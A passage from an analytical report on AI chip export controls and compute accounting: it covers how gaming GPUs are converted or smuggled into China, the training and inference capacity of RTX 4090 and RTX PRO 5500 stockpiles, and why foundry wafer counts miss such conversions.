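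The one order with a published price appears to have been for data-center accelerators rather than gaming cards. It covered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. Eight H100s at $32,000 would account for $256,000 of that. The same $281,000 would buy about 176 RTX 4090s at launch price, far more than would fit in a server. This order doesn't show what Earthmade's other orders contained, and *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) notes that the Justice Department did not identify the server maker. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the whole $300 million as trade in gaming cards.

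The same objection applies to the $2.5 billion case that prosecutors had filed about six months earlier against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others. That case also concerns servers with NVIDIA GPUs, and Kovar does not mention gaming cards when describing it. Prosecutions are also a poor sample of smuggling as a whole, because they cover only the shipments that investigators found. Investigators have good reason to pursue a $281,000 server before a $2,000 card, so smuggled gaming cards could be common and still rarely appear in indictments.

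### A no-export declaration at the shop

At least one American retailer now tries to stop such exports at the point of sale. In early October 2026, a customer of the computer chain Micro Center posted a form that the store in Tustin, California, had required him to sign. He was buying a complete PC with an RTX 5090 inside, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*, so the policy is not limited to loose cards. Staff told him the policy was about two days old, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Loja nos EUA obriga cliente a assinar termo* (2026).

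Morales (2026), in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, summed up the policy as "NO EXPORT - NO EXCEPTIONS." According to *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, buyers must give their legal name, address, telephone number and email address, and show government photo identification. They must also state where they will install the product and what they will use it for, and name the user if it is someone else. Micro Center refuses to sell to anyone who intends to send the product out of the United States, whatever the destination.

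Micro Center seems to have chosen to ask for the declaration. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) reports that the paperwork follows federal guidance on preventing diversion, but that federal law does not appear to require it. Micro Center may not be the only retailer with such a form. 凤凰网 mentions another internet user who said a different shop had asked for a similar, longer one the previous summer.

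The reports disagree about whether anyone could use the policy to trace a card. The form has no space for the GPU's serial number, according to 凤凰网. But HardverFokusz.hu's *Exporttilalom* (2026) reports that the store manager told the customer that the hardware was traceable by serial number and that the buyer accepted criminal liability. Both could be true if the shop stores the serial number with the receipt. Outlets in several countries covered the story, but nearly all of the detail comes from one customer's post, and Micro Center had not commented. The post establishes that one store used the form, but not that every branch does or that anyone checks the answers.

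The form's question about intended use matters to anyone counting AI chips, because no company earlier in the supply chain can answer it. However, the buyer is only stating a plan on the day of purchase, and can run AI models on the card in California without breaking the promise not to export it. Signing that promise probably deters casual resellers and makes it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance later, but it is unlikely to stop someone already prepared to lie on shipping documents.

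### Why the foundry's records stay the same

Conversion doesn't use any new silicon. If the 4,000 cards that one factory took apart in December 2023 were all RTX 4090s, they would represent the gross output of about 45 AD102 wafers. TSMC had finished and counted those wafers before NVIDIA's partners could build the cards, perhaps more than a year before the factory took them apart, since the RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022. When a worker in China moves one of the chips to another board, TSMC processes no new wafer and bills no one, so it has no reason to hear about the conversion.

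The next table follows one RTX 4090 through a conversion.

| Record | What it contains | Effect of the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry's wafer count | A finished AD102 wafer, with about 89 gross dies | None |
| Wafer map from testing | Which parts of the die work | None |
| NVIDIA's sales figures | Revenue from gaming | None |
| Board maker's serial number | A finished gaming card | The number may stay with an empty board |
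| Retailer's declaration, if there is one | The buyer's name and plans | None, unless the buyer reports a change |
| Workshop's own books | Cards bought and accelerators sold | A new entry |
| Server owner's inventory | Cards installed | A new entry once the card is in use |

Better record-keeping at the foundry wouldn't solve this. If TSMC fused every AD102 die itself and reported each one by its intended product, it would correctly list this die as an RTX 4090. A year later, with the chip in a server in China, the entry would still match what NVIDIA intended, but a count of AI accelerators based on it would be one short. Smuggling has the same effect on a count by country, because a foundry knows where it sent its dies but not where the finished cards ended up.

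Someone inspecting the server might be able to tell from NVIDIA's code on the chip that a supposed accelerator began as a gaming card. But the inspector would need access to the server room, and the workshops' customers have little reason to grant it.

The foundry's total is still useful as an upper limit. Workshops can't convert more AD102 chips than TSMC made, so a count that includes every shared die already includes the converted ones. Subtracting the gaming cards introduces the error. In the invented example of 80,000 usable dies, an agreement that excluded the 60,000 in gaming cards would count only 20,000 and miss every accelerator later made from the excluded cards.

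## How much AI work a stock of gaming cards could do

An agreement could safely leave gaming cards out of its count if they were of little use for AI. The conversions in China show that some buyers find them useful, but not how much AI work a large stock could do. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published Erich Grunewald's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, which IAPS believed was the first comprehensive analysis of the problem. Grunewald combined simulations of a Chinese stockpile with a review of the technical literature and interviews with experts in distributed computing. In 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still listed the repurposing of gaming GPUs for dangerous AI development as an open research question, citing Grunewald.

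### The IAPS forecast

The simulations cover three scenarios up to 2035. They follow a "stockpiler", meaning Chinese actors who try to get as many high-end gaming cards as they can.

| Scenario | How the stockpiler gets cards | How IAPS treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, without provoking stricter controls | Likely, if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and US policy on gaming cards changes little |
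| Massive investment | Much larger legal imports, with broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would probably react, so an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Legal imports from a smaller part of the market, plus smuggling | A test of what tighter policy could achieve |

IAPS concluded that a well-resourced effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. These forecasts depend heavily on how many cards a stockpiler could buy before the US government responded, which nobody could know in 2024.

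A high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-center GPU, and IAPS estimated that it offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. For training large models, IAPS expected data-center GPUs to be about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast by 2035. At a tenth of the price and a third of the speed, a gaming card does about 3.3 times as much training per dollar as a data-center GPU. If the price ratio stayed the same until 2035, it would then do about twice as much.

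IAPS estimated that even a cheap stockpile of gaming cards would provide a fifth or less of the computing power of the AI chips China makes itself. That would be enough to replicate OpenAI's GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing power as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to use. It would not be enough to keep up with the leading developers. IAPS also thought that Chinese buyers might not bother with gaming cards if they could get enough domestic chips, smuggled accelerators or foreign cloud services.

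### What limits a gaming card

The first limit is memory. A language model might have 13 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training. In the usual training method, each parameter needs 2 bytes for its value and 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how to change it. The optimizer, which makes the changes, needs another 12 bytes per parameter for a more precise copy of the value and two running averages.

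| Needed for training | Bytes per parameter | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 26 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 26 GB |
| Optimizer records | 12 | 156 GB |
| Total | 16 | 208 GB |

An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so training this model takes at least nine of them, compared with three accelerators with 80 GB each. The real number is higher because training also has to store activations, the intermediate results from each layer, until it has used them to calculate the gradients.

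Running the finished model takes much less memory. The parameters need 26 GB at 16 bits each, 13 GB at 8 bits or 6.5 GB at 4 bits. The model also caches intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the conversation. Meta's Llama 2 13B, a model of this size, has 40 layers and stores two lists of 5,120 numbers per layer for each token. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for a 4,096-token conversation takes up about 3.4 GB. With 8-bit parameters, the total is 16.4 GB, which fits on one RTX 4090.

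Larger models need more memory than a single gaming card has. NVIDIA says that at 4 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model needs at least 24 GB, a 70-billion-parameter model at least 40 GB, and a 120-billion-parameter model roughly 70 GB. Two RTX 5090s, with 32 GB each, could hold the 70-billion-parameter model but not the 120-billion-parameter one.

The second limit is memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read its memory. The RTX 4090 has more bandwidth than the L40S, but less than a third of the 3,350 GB/s that an H100 gets from HBM.

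Cards that share a job also have to exchange data. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that if the links between chips are too slow, the chips spend much of a training run waiting. NVIDIA connects its data-center accelerators through NVLink, a fast direct link, but RTX 4090s lack it and have to use PCIe, the ordinary connection for expansion cards. Platform Fools (2026), a hobbyist's blog, compared links between two GPUs in a home computer. Faster links helped most in training that splits the model's parameters between the cards, and helped less in other work. The test covered only one person's machine, but the result is what one would expect from the amount of data each job moves.

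The last limit is power. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 W. At IAPS's ratio for 2025, three of them would replace one H100, and they would draw up to 1,350 W together, nearly twice the H100's 700 W. A million RTX 4090s would need up to 450 MW before cooling. Even for a home PC with two RTX 5090s, NVIDIA's *How to Build a Multi-GPU AI PC* recommends a power supply of at least 1,800 W.

### Training on 64 RTX 4090s

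In *MEPipe*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how far software could get around the memory and link problems. Most of the team was at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI sponsored the computing. They trained Llama 2 models on 64 RTX 4090s, eight to a server, and compared the results with those from 32 A100s, data-center accelerators that NVIDIA launched in 2020. The A100s had 80 GB of memory each and could exchange data within a server at 600 GB/s, compared with 64 GB/s for the RTX 4090s. The A100 servers also had a network eight times as fast.

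Tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a model, splits every layer across several cards. The cards must exchange results at each layer, which is too much traffic for PCIe. Pipeline parallelism gives each card a run of consecutive layers, so each card only has to pass results to the next one. This needs far less communication, but cards sit idle at the beginning and end of each training step, and the first card has to store activations from several batches at once.

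MEPipe is a pipeline method that cuts each training text into slices. It starts calculating gradients for early slices sooner, so the cards can discard activations earlier. In its developers' comparison, using four slices reduced peak activation memory by more than 70%. MEPipe also postpones part of the gradient calculation to fill time when the cards would otherwise be idle, which made training 9.4% faster in one test.

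The next table gives the time for one training step on 128 texts of 4,096 tokens each, and each card's useful arithmetic in trillions of operations per second.

| Model | 64 RTX 4090s | 32 A100s | Per RTX 4090 | Per A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.17 s | 3.22 s | 111.7 | 220.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.85 s | 6.13 s | 116.0 | 221.4 |
| Llama 2 34B | 17.04 s | 16.17 s | 101.5 | 213.9 |

Two RTX 4090s did about as much work as one A100. On the 13B model, the gaming cards reached 70% utilisation, almost the same as the A100's 71%, when measured against their peak for the 32-bit running totals that Sun and colleagues used. The team reports 35% because it measures against the card's peak for 16-bit totals, which is twice as high. The 35% figure therefore doesn't show that memory or communication held the cards back badly.

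So on this cluster, once the software had dealt with the limits of memory and links, most of the remaining gap came from the half rate. A card without the half rate might have come much closer to an A100, although faster arithmetic would also require more bandwidth from the links.

MEPipe helped with the smaller models but was not essential. The best older method took 1.09 times as long as MEPipe on the 7B model and 1.36 times as long on the 13B model. Even with that method, the 64 gaming cards would have trained the 13B model at about three-quarters of the A100 cluster's speed. Only one of the older methods could fit the 34B model into memory.

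The gaming cards were also much cheaper. At the prices Sun and colleagues use, an eight-card RTX 4090 server cost about $30,000 and an eight-card A100 server about $150,000. The gaming cluster needed twice as many servers to reach roughly the same speed, but it cost $240,000, while the A100 cluster cost $600,000, or 2.5 times as much. The gaming cluster used more electricity, but the team calculated that at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the A100s would take about 24 years to save enough on electricity to offset their higher price. This estimate leaves out cooling and floor space. The A100 was also an old product by then, and a comparison with newer accelerators could give a different ratio.

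These were speed tests of 100 steps each, not complete training runs. The team imitated clusters of up to 2,048 accelerators by giving the 64 cards less work per step. That reproduces some of the idle time of a large cluster, but not its extra network traffic or card failures. Based on experience with A100s, the team estimated that hardware failures would take up less than 5% of training time on a thousand RTX 4090s. Cards that a workshop has taken apart and rebuilt may well fail more often.

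The measured speed of 116 trillion operations per second per card gives a rough idea of what larger stocks could do. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 13-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 2, takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. The 64 cards would need about eight months. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but a common outside estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take about two million card-days, or 100 days on 20,000 cards. It would take 200 days if the larger cluster were half as efficient.

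IAPS's claim about GPT-4 is therefore plausible, and 20,000 cards is not a large number for a foundry, since about 225 wafers hold that many AD102 dies, including defective ones. An agreement that excluded gaming cards could miss enough computing power to train a model at the level of the 2023 frontier. It is much more doubtful that such a stock could train a current frontier model, because that would need far more cards in one cluster, and the measurements stop at 64 cards.

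Fine-tuning an existing model is easier than training one from scratch. A single RTX 4090 can fine-tune a model with more than 100 billion parameters if software keeps most of the parameters and optimizer state in the computer's main memory. The software loads them onto the card in pieces, although moving the data takes time. A limit on large training clusters would not stop this kind of fine-tuning.

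### Running finished models

Inference, or running a finished model, suits gaming cards better, because separate cards can answer separate users without exchanging any data. The usual bottleneck is memory bandwidth. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so for a single conversation:

Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For the 13-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, reading the parameters alone limits an RTX 4090 to about 78 tokens per second. A server can produce more tokens per second by handling several conversations at once, since it reads the parameters only once for all of them. But each conversation needs its own cache, so the card's memory limits the number of conversations. The table assumes that every conversation has reached 4,096 tokens and that the chip reads all the caches for each new token.

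| | RTX 4090 | L40S | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 GB | 48 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 864 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Conversations that fit | 3 | 10 | 19 |
| Most tokens per second, all conversations | 131 | 186 | 829 |
| Price used | $1,599 | $12,300 | $32,000 |
| Tokens per second per $1,000 | 82 | 15 | 26 |

On these figures, an H100 does the work of about six RTX 4090s but costs as much as 20. The gaming card gives roughly three times as much output per dollar, or about twice as much at the $2,700 price in China after the 2023 export rule. The L40S gives the least output per dollar, because it sells at a data-center price but has slightly less memory bandwidth than the gaming card.

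These are upper limits calculated from specifications, so they are weaker evidence than the timed training runs. Real software will fall short of them by different amounts on different cards, and the prices leave out the rest of the server. Many newer models have a smaller cache per token, which would let an RTX 4090 handle more conversations than the table shows. A model that needs 70 GB would fill almost all the memory of three RTX 4090s, and the cards would then have to exchange data over PCIe.

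For models that fit on one or two cards, though, a stock of gaming cards provides useful and probably cheap inference capacity. The cards don't need to work as one machine, so their owner could spread them across many ordinary buildings, where an inspector looking for large data centers would have trouble finding them. The foundry's count is therefore more valuable for tracking inference capacity than for tracking large training runs, which need enough cards in one place to be noticeable.

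### How the forecast has held up

Large buyers seem to have preferred AI accelerators to gaming cards. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total. At IAPS's ratio of three to one, a million gaming cards would be worth about 330,000 data-center GPUs, or half of the middle estimate. This suggests that gaming cards have been a secondary source. It doesn't contradict IAPS's forecast, because IAPS had named smuggling as one factor in whether anyone would build the stockpile.

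The three scenarios all depend on how the United States and its allies restrict sales, so they did not cover the import restriction that China imposed in May 2026. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China*, Chinese customs told logistics companies and card makers that it would not approve imports of the RTX 5090 D v2, which NVIDIA had designed for China under the US rules. A stockpiler who relied on legal imports would have lost access to that card. The weaker RTX 5080 was still on sale in China and outside US export controls, according to Asia Times.

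Jon Peddie Research considers the RTX 5090 D v2 unsuitable for serious AI work because NVIDIA cut its memory from 32 GB to 24 GB and narrowed its memory bus. This judgment is too strong if it rests mainly on memory size, since the RTX 4090s in the MEPipe tests also had 24 GB. Factory managers had similarly worried that the earlier RTX 4090D would be too weak to train language models, but according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*, tests found it only about 10% slower than the RTX 4090 in AI work, and owners could overclock it to make up the difference.

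Chinese companies may be gaining another legal way to buy accelerators. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for data-center chips such as NVIDIA's H200. IFP, an American think tank, notes that applicants must certify that the exports will not reduce supply to US customers. If BIS grants many licences, buyers will have less reason to settle for gaming cards.

The speed gap between AI accelerators and gaming cards is probably growing faster than IAPS expected. For 16-bit training with 32-bit accumulation, NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second, six times the RTX 4090's rate. The newer B200 peaks at about 2,250 trillion, nearly 11 times the RTX 5090's rate. Real training runs fall well short of these peaks, so the practical gaps are smaller, but IAPS's threefold figure for 2025 now looks low.

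OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but a stockpile built on IAPS's schedule might not have done the amount of computing expected for that model until 2029. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists stockpiling legal chips as a way around its scheme, but still says an agreement aimed at the most powerful models could probably exempt consumer GPUs. The stockpile's slow pace supports that view. The exemption would be harder to defend if the agreement also tried to limit fine-tuning or the number of copies of a model someone could run.

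## The GB202 die and China's 2026 orders for the RTX PRO 5500

NVIDIA can redirect dies by the wafer by choosing which card to put them in, whereas workshops rebuild gaming cards one at a time after they have been sold. In September 2026, NVIDIA began listing a workstation card called the RTX PRO 5500. It has the same chip as the RTX 5090, the company's top gaming card, and much more memory. By late October, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered millions of RTX PRO 5500s, mainly for AI.

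TSMC makes the GB202 die used in both cards, the largest graphics die of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. According to NVIDIA's Blackwell white paper, the die measures 750 mm², nearly a quarter larger than AD102. A complete GB202 has 192 SMs, which contain 24,576 shader cores.

### The GB202 family

NVIDIA advertises these cards by their "AI TOPS", which counts 4-bit operations with the sparse shortcut, according to a footnote in the RTX PRO 5000 data sheet (NVIDIA, 2026). Halving the figure removes the shortcut, and multiplying the result by 4 bits gives TPP, so the TPP of a GB202 card is twice its AI TOPS.

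| Card | Market | Shader cores | Memory | Memory bandwidth | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 21,760 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 6,704 |
| RTX 5090D | Gaming, China | 21,760 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 4,750 |
| RTX 5090 D v2 | Gaming, China | 21,760 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | 4,750 |
| RTX PRO 5000 | Workstation | 14,080 | 48 GB | 1,344 GB/s | 4,128 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Workstation | 21,760 | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | Probably under 4,800 |
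| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstation | 24,064 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 8,000 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Data center | 24,064 | 96 GB | 1,597 GB/s | 8,000 |
| RTX 6000D | AI inference, China | Not published | 84 GB | About 1,398 GB/s | Not published |

NVIDIA sells the RTX PRO 6000 for both workstations and servers. It comes in a 600 W workstation edition, a 300 W edition for workstations with up to four cards, and a fanless server edition. All three have 96 GB of memory and four display outputs. The server edition's power limit is adjustable between 400 and 600 W, so a die that suits one edition will often suit another.

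The RTX PRO 5500 is harder to classify. Its full name includes "Workstation Edition", but ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) describes it as aimed at rack-mounted workstations with air or liquid cooling, and a rack of those would look much like a small data center. Its owner can also split it into two independent GPUs with 42 GB each, which is useful when several people or programs share a machine.

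Binning separates the GB202 cards less well than the AD102 cards. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* lists 170 active SMs for both the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 5500, so a die with 170 working SMs could go into either.

The RTX 5090 uses all 512 bits of the die's memory bus, while the RTX PRO 5500 reportedly uses 416. A die with a fault in one of its memory controllers could therefore be unfit for the $2,000 gaming card but still work in the far more expensive workstation card. That would reverse the usual order, in which the more expensive card needs the better die.

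### The cards NVIDIA cut down for China

A card's core count is a poor guide to whether it can be exported. The RTX 5090D, which NVIDIA launched in China in early 2025, has as many cores and as much memory as the RTX 5090. NVIDIA lowered only its AI speed, from 3,352 to 2,375 AI TOPS. That brought its TPP to 4,750, just under the 4,800 at which US controls begin to cover cards not designed or marketed for data centers.

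In April 2025 the US government added limits on how fast a chip can move data. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* carries a Reuters summary of the Financial Times' reporting, which gives the numbers. Intel told customers that a chip would need a licence if it reached any of three levels:

- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth
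- 1,700 GB/s for the two together

TrendForce gives the same figures but takes them from the same Financial Times report, so the public source is still Intel's message to its customers. NVIDIA's later designs support that message, because two of its cards for Chinese buyers have 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

The RTX 5090D has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, well over the new limit, and Notebookcheck lists it among the cards that the US restrictions eventually blocked. NVIDIA replaced it with the RTX 5090 D v2. According to a leak that 3DTested republished in June 2025, the v2 has a 384-bit memory bus running at 28 gigabits per second per line, for a bandwidth of 384 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344 GB/s. The leak also listed the v2's chip as GB202-240, while the RTX 5090D's is GB202-250. An inspector who knew these codes could tell the two versions apart before board assembly.

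NVIDIA designed the RTX 6000D, a cut-down version of the RTX PRO 6000, for AI companies. Its specification seems to have changed. heise online's *Cat and mouse* reported early plans for 1.7 to 1.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about the same as an RTX PRO 6000 and too much for the April limits. Tom's Hardware later reported about 1,398 GB/s.

The RTX 6000D sold badly at first. It cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000), and sample tests showed it was slower than the RTX 5090, which Chinese buyers could find on the grey market for less than half the price, according to the South China Morning Post. The large technology companies were also waiting to see whether they could get NVIDIA's H20, a data-center accelerator. Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025) relayed a report that China's internet regulator had then told companies to stop testing the card and cancel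 their orders.

The Standard's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* quotes earlier forecasts from JPMorgan of about 1.5 million cards in the second half of 2025 and from Morgan Stanley of 2 million in the pipeline. Several companies had talked of ordering tens of thousands of cards before the regulator acted. An estimate of Chinese computing power based on the banks' forecasts would have been far too high.

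### How the RTX PRO 5500 fits the limits

The RTX PRO 5500 has a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, 2 GB/s below the limit, and NVIDIA apparently slowed the memory to get there. Each memory line on the RTX PRO 6000 runs at 28 gigabits per second, according to TechPowerUp. At that speed, the RTX PRO 5500's 416-bit bus would reach 1,456 GB/s, which is over the limit. To stay at 1,398 GB/s, each line has to run at about 26.9 gigabits per second, or 4% slower.

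The 416-bit figure is uncertain. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, notes that it comes from the board maker PNY, that it would require an unusual mix of memory chips, and that the real width might be 448 bits. Even with a 448-bit bus, NVIDIA would have had to slow the memory, because at 28 gigabits per second the bandwidth would reach 1,568 GB/s.

The card also passes the other two tests. Its PCIe 5.0 connection to the rest of the computer carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. Counting both directions, the card's total bandwidth is about 1,526 GB/s, below the combined limit of 1,700 GB/s. NVIDIA would have little room to add a fast link between cards, since anything above about 170 GB/s would exceed that limit.

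Computing speed is a bigger obstacle. If its tensor cores ran as fast as the RTX 5090's, the RTX PRO 5500 would have a TPP of about 6,700. Scaling the RTX PRO 6000's TPP by SM count gives about 7,200. Both figures are far above the limit of 4,800. Unless an exception in the rules covers the card, NVIDIA must have slowed its AI arithmetic, as it did for the RTX 5090D, by at least 28%.

A slowdown also fits the reporting better. At the launch, Tom's Hardware expected the RTX PRO 5500 to perform comparably to the RTX 5090, which is reasonable for graphics given their equal core counts. But *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) compares the card's performance to that of the RTX 6000D, which had trailed the RTX 5090 in tests.

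Even with that cut, the RTX PRO 5500 could train models up to 43% faster than the RTX 5090, which has a higher TPP. A TPP of 4,800 allows 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. NVIDIA's other large workstation cards keep their full 16-bit speed when using 32-bit running totals. If the RTX PRO 5500 does the same, it could run at 300 trillion, whereas the RTX 5090 drops to 209.5 trillion.

### What the extra memory buys

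The advantage for running a model depends on the model's size. The next table repeats the earlier upper-limit calculation for a 13-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, with every conversation at 4,096 tokens.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 5500 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 84 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Conversations that fit | 5 | 21 | 19 |
| Most tokens per second, all conversations | 301 | 352 | 829 |
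| Cards needed for a model that takes up 70 GB | 3 | 1 | 1 |

On the small model, the RTX PRO 5500 produces only 17% more output than the RTX 5090 despite having 2.6 times as much memory, because it reads that memory more slowly. The extra memory helps more with larger models, since one RTX PRO 5500 can hold a 70 GB model that would otherwise have to be split between three RTX 5090s. At about $11,400, the price in the Chinese orders, the card also produces slightly more tokens per dollar on the small model than an H100 at $32,000.

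### Orders for millions of cards

A week before the RTX PRO 5500 orders became public, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* cited the Financial Times' finding that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million NVIDIA gaming and workstation GPUs for AI. IAPS had thought it might take ten years to collect hundreds of thousands or millions of gaming cards. IAPS left out workstation cards, so the two figures aren't fully comparable, but the purchases suggest that its estimate was too long.

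On 20 October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s at about $11,400 each, citing people familiar with the orders (carried by BNN Bloomberg as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). It also reported that orders from all Chinese customers had passed 6 million. One source had heard that NVIDIA could make no more than 3 million cards for the whole world in 2027, and another had heard that partners might receive only 5 to 10% of what they had asked for.

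All three of Reuters' sources expected the companies to use the cards mainly for inference (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). NVIDIA had promised samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. In 2025 Chinese companies had ignored the similar RTX 6000D partly because they hoped Washington would allow something better. By October 2026 much of that hope had gone. NVIDIA had stopped making the RTX 6000D, and the card's price in China had doubled, according to 권.

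Few of these orders are backed by a public document. The exception is a much smaller order from Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, which disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s and warned that shortages or foreign technology controls could delay or reduce the delivery. The larger totals come from anonymous sources, and HardverFokusz's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) notes that the companies had not confirmed them.

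### Deliveries so far

The November reports lowered expectations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cited Bloomberg's estimate that Chinese buyers would get "some tens of thousands" of cards over the next few months. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gives a schedule of thousands of cards by December, tens of thousands in February, and perhaps 700,000 in total by the end of 2027. The last number is an internal projection by one of the main buyers, and NVIDIA did not confirm any of these figures.

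By 2 December, Chinese orders had passed 10 million cards, while NVIDIA planned to make 6 million over one to two years. *중, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026) cites The Information for both figures. The planned total is double the earlier 3 million, but the annual rate is the same if NVIDIA spreads production over two years.

The estimates are hard to reconcile. If NVIDIA makes 3 million cards in 2027 and China receives 700,000, buyers in other countries would have to take 2.3 million, which seems like a lot for a workstation card at this price. Either NVIDIA will make fewer than 3 million or Chinese buyers will get more than they expect.

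The rise in orders from 6 to 10 million cards in six weeks is also weak evidence that buyers need more cards. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to order ten times what it needs, and several buyers may be competing to supply the same final customer. Ten million cards at $11,000 each would cost $110 billion, more than NVIDIA's total sales in the quarter to July 2026. Planned production and deliveries are better guides to computing power than orders.

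If 700,000 cards arrive, they would match about 210,000 H100s in peak 16-bit speed, assuming a TPP of 4,800, or about 290,000 in memory bandwidth. That is a third to nearly half of Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025, but buyers would have obtained these cards legally.

정 also reports that ByteDance and other companies found in early tests that they could connect many RTX PRO 5500s to pretrain small AI models. Pretraining is the main stage of training and requires the most computation. The tests were probably modest, since NVIDIA had promised the first samples only for December, but the result is plausible given the MEPipe experiments with weaker cards. Buyers who plan to use the cards for inference might therefore later use them for training.

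### How many wafers this takes

The earlier formula gives about 70 gross GB202 dies on a 300 mm wafer (94 minus 24 for the edge). At the same illustrative defect density, 47% of them would have no defects. But the RTX PRO 5500 needs only 170 of the die's 192 SMs, so NVIDIA can probably use many of the defective dies. The table shows the minimum, if every die works, and a more cautious case in which 80% do.

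| RTX PRO 5500 cards | Wafers if every die works | Wafers if 80% work |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 (one buyer's projection for China by the end of 2027) | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| 3 million (reported maximum for 2027) | 42,900 | 53,600 |
| 6 million (reported plan for one to two years) | 85,700 | 107,100 |
| 10 million (reported Chinese orders) | 142,900 | 178,600 |

TSMC, or an inspector with its records, would notice an extra 43,000 wafers of one design. But TSMC's count would be the same if those wafers supplied 3 million RTX 5090s, or a mixture of gaming, workstation and server cards.

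### What moves dies between the cards

The RTX PRO 5500 is priced far above the RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* reports a listing at $17,999, and even the $11,400 price in the Chinese orders is nearly six times the gaming card's launch price. The extra 52 GB of memory probably costs far less than the $9,400 difference, so NVIDIA makes much more profit on each die it moves from a gaming card to a workstation card, provided the workstation card sells.

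Three million RTX PRO 5500s need 252 million GB of GDDR7, enough for almost 7.9 million RTX 5090s. If memory is the scarce part, each workstation card NVIDIA makes could displace more than two gaming cards, and some GB202 dies might be left without memory. NVIDIA would still have reason to favour the workstation card, because it sells for about $136 per gigabyte of memory in the Chinese orders, compared with $62 for the RTX 5090 at launch.

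Reuters' sources gave another explanation for the shortage. They expected NVIDIA to use much of its TSMC capacity for Rubin, its next data-center platform. This may explain only part of the shortage, because Rubin uses a newer manufacturing process than GB202, so TSMC can't simply switch capacity from one to the other.

Laws can shift the split suddenly. The April 2025 limits required a licence to export the RTX 5090D to China, and the Chinese regulator then discouraged purchases of its professional counterpart. On 16 November 2026, according to 정, BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Those companies had been renting NVIDIA's best accelerators abroad, so the rule gives them another reason to want RTX PRO 5500s at home. But Chinese customs had already stopped approving imports of the RTX 5090 D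 v2 in May, and could do the same with the RTX PRO 5500.

### Has NVIDIA cut the supply of gaming cards?

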